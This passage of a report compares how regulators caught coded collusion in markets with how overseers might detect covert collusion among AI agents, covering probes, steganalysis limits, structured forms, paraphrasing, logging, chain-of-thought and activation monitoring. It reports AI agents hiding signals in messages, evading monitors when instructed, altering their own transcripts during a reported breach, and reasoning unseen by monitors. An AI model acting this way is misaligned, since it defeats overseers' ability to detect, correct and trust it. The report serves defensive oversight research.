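A probe that detects the instruction could be useful if an attacker slipped the instruction into an agent's input, or if the goal came from training. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents and removed all mention of collusion from their prompts. The better probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly. But at the threshold set on the earlier data, it also flagged 21 to 28 percent of the honest groups, so an overseer would have to reset the threshold before relying on the probe.

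The colluders in these tests mostly didn't try to avoid the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all the agents about the monitoring, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 71 percent. When they also instructed the colluders to evade the monitoring, it fell to 55 percent. Resetting the probe's threshold reversed much of the drop.

### Agents that belong to different companies

The most informative detectors need a level of access that companies rarely have to each other's agents. For example, a marketplace where suppliers' agents submit bids can log the bids but usually can't look inside the suppliers' models.

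| Detector | What it observes | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partner and outsider test | The recipient's reaction | The recipient's full prompts and a way to run its model |
| Colosseum | Joint actions and messages | Everyone's actions and possible rewards, and the coalition's members |
| Probes | Internal activity | The activations of every agent |
| Black-box detector | Messages, timing and use of tools | The platform's logs and examples of honest behaviour |

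*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes the black-box detector in the last row. The detector would search many runs for links between what agents write and who wins, and shuffle the agents' identities to see whether those links depend on who they are. It would also look for unusual wording, timing or tool use. Examples of honest behaviour would set the threshold for an alarm. Ghanem plans to test the detector against colluders that keep changing their code in response to it, which most of the other experiments leave out.

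Ghanem has not yet measured how well the detector works. Ghanem labels the figures in the study's results tables as illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence of the detector's error rates.

The study does set out a mathematical limit on any detector of this kind. Reading messages can't help at all when coded and innocent ones have the same distribution, and Ghanem's formula covers cases in which they differ slightly. If *ε* is the relative entropy between innocent and coded behaviour, then

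share of collusion caught ≤ false-alarm rate + √(*ε*/2).

*ε* is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *ε* is 0.005 and the overseer accepts a false alarm rate of 1 percent, no detector can catch more than 6 percent of the collusion. If the overseer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, the limit falls to 3.5 percent. TransCanada's price endings were much less well hidden, at about 1.6 nats per offer.

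But small differences add up over a long record. If each of 100 independent messages contributed 0.005 nats, the limit would rise from 6 to 51 percent. An overseer who combines evidence from many exchanges is therefore more likely to find a faint signal than one who judges each exchange separately.

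## Which regulatory methods carry over to AI agents

Regulators could close a channel without decoding every signal, by changing what companies could file, who could see it and when. Most of those changes have a counterpart for AI agents.

An overseer's power to make such changes depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues' framework has three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change anything. Under federated governance, several organisations' agents meet on a platform with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on the internet and nobody governs all of them. The FCC's auctions resembled federated governance, since the FCC wrote the rules but didn't control the bidders. Earnings calls are closer to open environments.

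| Method | Example from a market | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove fields with no legitimate use | The airline decree banned labels on empty footnotes | Fixed forms replace free text |
| Make every message binding | Airlines could list only fares that were on sale | A stated price counts as an order |
| Limit permitted values | The FCC offered a menu of nine bids | The platform rounds numbers and rewords text |
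| Delay or aggregate data | The FCC hid bidders' names until the auction ended | Agents can't see others' recent answers or prices |
| Give outsiders the same data at the same time | Reservation systems got fare changes no later than airlines did | The overseer gets a live feed of all messages |
| Keep records | Airlines kept their advertisements for three years | The platform logs every message and action |

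### Replacing free text with forms

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass work to each other on fixed forms, which they call structured handoffs. For example, an agent that sorts insurance claims would send the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and a list of supporting documents instead of a paragraph about the claim.

They recommend forms mainly to prevent mistakes. In one of their examples, a contractor asks for a trip to Sydney, and the booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. A form with a blank for the departure airport would have made the agent ask. So forms can improve the agents' work, whereas the ban on ticket dates took something useful away from at least a few travellers.

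Even with a form, an agent can hide a message in the order of the documents it lists, much as it could in an empty footnote. Five documents can be listed in 120 orders, enough to carry 6.9 bits, and the order probably doesn't matter to the agent that assesses the claim. The platform can remove this channel by sorting the list itself.

The main drawback of forms is that they have room only for what their designer expected. An agent that notices an edited photograph may have nowhere to mention it, and adding a comment box would bring back free text. Forms therefore suit routine work much better than research or negotiation.

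Message forms also cover only official messages. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment called the AI Village, where one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, because each one that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The file name misled them by accident and was not a signal, but a message form would not have prevented the confusion.

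### Making messages binding

A marketplace could treat any price an agent states as an order that others can accept. None of the pricing experiments were designed to test this rule, but they give a rough idea of how well it would work. Agrawal and colleagues' sellers asked for higher prices when they could send messages, but Fish and colleagues' sellers kept prices high without any way to talk. The rule may help against coordination through messages, but it does little about agents that coordinate through the prices themselves.

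The rule also works only if someone has time to accept the offer. An airline that raised its fares over a weekend risked few sales, and an agent that posts a price for a tenth of a second risks almost none. A platform would have to require each offer to stay open for a minimum time.

Making every suggestion binding would probably hinder useful work more than any other remedy, because agents often need to discuss things before they commit. A buyer's agent may want to ask whether a supplier could deliver in two batches, or suggest three possible dates. Agents would make fewer such suggestions if each one were binding. A platform could apply the rule only to prices and quantities, but that would still allow general talk like the airlines' "capacity discipline".

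### Limiting values and rewording messages

Limiting the permitted values does little harm when the message is a number. A platform that accepts only whole-dollar prices stops traders from signalling through the cents, as they did in the TransCanada example, and hardly any trade depends on pricing to the cent.

The nearest equivalent in ordinary language to a menu of nine amounts is to let software choose the words, so that the sender controls only the meaning. Reid and colleagues recommend paraphrasing messages before delivery, and expect this to block many hidden signals but not all. The security experiment by Dineen and colleagues supports this caution, since rewording disrupted an established convention but did not stop new ones from forming.

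Agrawal and colleagues' harsher limit of a few characters at a time made almost no difference to prices when sellers were also threatened with shutdown. Such a limit may therefore be least effective when sellers have the strongest incentive to collude.

Rewording also introduces mistakes. The meaning may have changed in about one in eighteen of Denamganaï's later cases, a rate that might be acceptable for casual messages but not for a contract or a medical dose. Exempting exact terms, numbers and computer code from rewording would solve this problem, but agents could still hide messages in the exempted text.

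### Delaying and aggregating data

Reid and colleagues suggest blind voting, in which each agent gives its first answer before seeing anyone else's. They want to stop agents from copying one another's errors, but the method also prevents an agent from basing its first answer on a signal hidden in another agent's answer.

Experiments on pricing agents suggest that the benefit of hiding data varies widely between models. Hiding one seller's past prices from the other removed about two thirds of the markup with a version of DeepSeek-R1, but only about a quarter with GPT-5-mini.

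For AI agents, the length of a delay should depend on how many exchanges it prevents. Alberta's four-hour lag allowed at most six responses a day. Two agents that each reply within a second or two could complete about 275 rounds, as many as the 1996–97 spectrum auction had, in under twenty minutes. A delay that lasts until the task is over, like the FCC's, doesn't need to be adjusted for the agents' speed.

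Many tasks can't wait that long. An agent that restocks a shop has to know what its supplier has in stock today. The supplier can publish its total stock without revealing which competitor just placed an order, but an agent arranging a delivery needs to know whom it is dealing with.

### Giving the overseer the same view

Travel agents received the same fare data as airlines but not the software that sorted it across routes. An overseer with millions of raw log entries could be in a similar position. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching a readable summary to every handoff, mapping which agents pass information to which, and giving reviewers software that searches and groups the logs.

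This helps most when the message lies in the links between filings, and less when the parties share a private convention, because an overseer can see every message and still not know the rule. The outsider in Denamganaï's experiment had the public history but hardly reacted to the code.

Sending everything to the other agents as well would be a mistake. Alberta's hourly report gave all the power companies the same data, and the commission concluded that it had helped some of them raise prices. Broad access also threatens privacy. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models summarising meetings leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40 percent, even when explicitly instructed to protect it. They advise giving each agent only the data it may pass on. The overseer could still receive a full feed under that rule, but the feed could not be public.

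### Keeping records

The airline decree that the Department of Justice published in 1994 required airlines to record when they filed a last ticket date and which fares and routes it covered. They had to be able to retrieve these records promptly.

As a counterpart, Reid and colleagues propose logging every agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate results. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, or investigators may know which model sent a message but not which copy. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires this kind of logging. Reid and colleagues would also record what the recipient inferred from each message. That entry would be a little like the Delta employee's note about "obvious retaliation", although a model's account of its own inference may be wrong.

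The investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident severely tested such records. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out others it had missed, so a log is much better evidence if the agents can't write to it.

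Someone also has to inspect the records. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and test specific claims, such as whether monitors cover every internal use of a model. The two have announced a first pilot with OpenAI. These evaluators would be more independent than the airlines' compliance officers, who worked for the airlines.

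Reading the logs takes people's time, and tired reviewers start approving things by reflex. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue gets too long, which means that proper inspection slows the work.

### Written reasoning as evidence of intent

Records of bids and fares rarely showed why a company had acted, so investigators turned to employees' notes and recorded phone calls. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers.

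Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers could read a model's written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Henry notes that OpenAI says its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

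Nasdaq dealers left good evidence on tape because they couldn't enforce their convention without telling one another when someone broke it. A chain of thought is similarly useful as evidence when the model needs it to do the task. Reid and colleagues say that some tasks require certain content to appear in the reasoning, even though the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Models now need to write down much less of their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, describes several changes that weaken oversight. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models had managed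 only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Maths problems are only a rough guide to other work, but recognising that a bid ending in 378 refers to Rochester should take much less reasoning than a 40-minute problem.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. In the institute's December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning shows and at getting past monitors when researchers tell them to, although OpenAI had earlier found models surprisingly poor at controlling their reasoning.

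The cause of incomplete written reasoning may be hard to remove. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links more reasoning without written steps to lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also increase unwritten reasoning. A model's written reasoning can therefore become less complete even if nobody trains it to hide anything.

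OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but still expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures.

Training may reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for the mutual information between its reasoning and its final output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about that output. If a model approves half of all loans, for example, its decision carries one bit of uncertainty. If someone who reads the reasoning correctly predicts 90 percent of approvals and 90 percent of rejections, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning has provided 0.53 bits.

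Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models with deliberately degraded reasoning. Monitoring improved in all three, which suggests that the models weren't inventing a private code. But mutual information doesn't depend on who can read the text, so a consistent private code could score as highly as plain English. An overseer would still have to check that an ordinary reader benefits.

Developers can also damage this evidence. An airline employee who expected government lawyers to read every note would write more carefully, and a model could learn to do the same if training penalised suspicious reasoning. Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training rewards.

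For now, a written plan to keep prices high is useful evidence if other records support it, but the lack of one is weak evidence of innocence. In Lee's experiment, written talk of collusion was a poor guide to prices. UK AISI still thinks other methods can't fully replace visible reasoning.

### Readings of internal activity

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, an overseer may be able to find traces of it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text with two copies of the model. The first copy writes a description of the activations, and the second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about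 what the model was computing.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model "believed, but did not say" that someone was evaluating it. Anthropic supported these findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompts. The findings are the best argument for using internal readings as evidence of intent, because they show what the model believed even though it never said so, much as if an investigator could learn what an employee thought without needing a note.

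But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. An investigator who doubts the translation of a foreign phone call can have a second translator listen to the recording, but nobody can read activations directly, so any check on the description has to be indirect. One of the collusion probes in the previous section had a related weakness. It seemed to detect a decision to collude but was mostly detecting what was in the prompt.

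Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

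Investigators may not have the tools or access they need. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and this incident is a good example.

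### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A sceptic could argue that regulators faced an easier problem in these markets than they would with AI agents. The codes had to be simple enough for a rival to guess, and exchanging signals took days or weeks. The people involved feared prison or fines, and they left notes about what they were doing. AI agents may differ in all these respects.

Two agents built on the same model don't need to guess as much. In some tests by Dineen and colleagues, copies of one model gave messages the same meanings before they had exchanged any. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random picks from three wrong answers would match about 33 percent of the time.

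Parallel behaviour is weaker evidence of communication between agents than between companies, because a shared model is often another plausible explanation. The European Court of Justice's test for parallel conduct would therefore be harder to meet.

AI agents also act much faster than the airlines did. The airlines submitted fare changes roughly once a day, and the Department of Justice still spent about three years investigating them. Human reviewers can't read the output of thousands of agents, so overseers use other models as monitors. But a monitor built on the same model as the agents may have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues recommend using a different model for checking, which helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors.

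Fear of punishment is also harder to reproduce in AI agents. Under the airline decree, employees who worked on fares had to certify every year that breaking the decree could lead to a criminal conviction. Mercury stopped its coded bids after the FCC sent bidders a notice about them. An agent has no savings or liberty to lose, and it may lack the reason High Plains had to complain about a rival. Regulators can still fine the company that runs the agent, but a fine deters the company only if it can control what its agent does.

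### What overseers can do that regulators couldn't

An overseer who controls the agents, such as their developer, can retrain them or change their instructions and then measure the result. The government couldn't rewrite an airline executive's goals this way. Changing the agents doesn't always work, and those in Dineen and colleagues' experiment signalled despite orders to keep the information confidential, but a failed attempt is less burdensome than a ten-year decree.

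An overseer can also experiment on past events, as Denamganaï did with reworded messages. The recipient's reaction can then provide some of the evidence that used to come from an employee's note, without anyone deciding what the agent intended.

Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known failures among the actions that human reviewers check. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted signals, the overseer can estimate that they miss about one in five signals of that kind. Cramton and Schwartz had no such estimate, because nobody knew how many signals the auction contained. But the estimate would be of little use for kinds of signal that nobody thought to plant.

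Testing of AI agents can start before any harm occurs. The FCC learned what bidders could do with the last three digits of their bids only after it had opened real auctions. Reid and colleagues recommend first running the whole system of agents in an isolated environment, because agents that are safe on their own can still behave badly together. They would start with a few agents and limited powers, and add more as confidence grows.

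These advantages depend on access and preparation. An overseer needs an unaltered log, the complete prompts and a working copy of the model, and investigators of the Hugging Face incident lacked at least the working copy. Developers could fix that by keeping each model for as long as they keep its logs. On a platform where several companies' agents meet, the operator would also need each company's permission to run its model, or a rule requiring participants to grant it. Without that access, the operator can still redesign the forms and delay the data, much as the FCC did without seeing inside bidders' offices.
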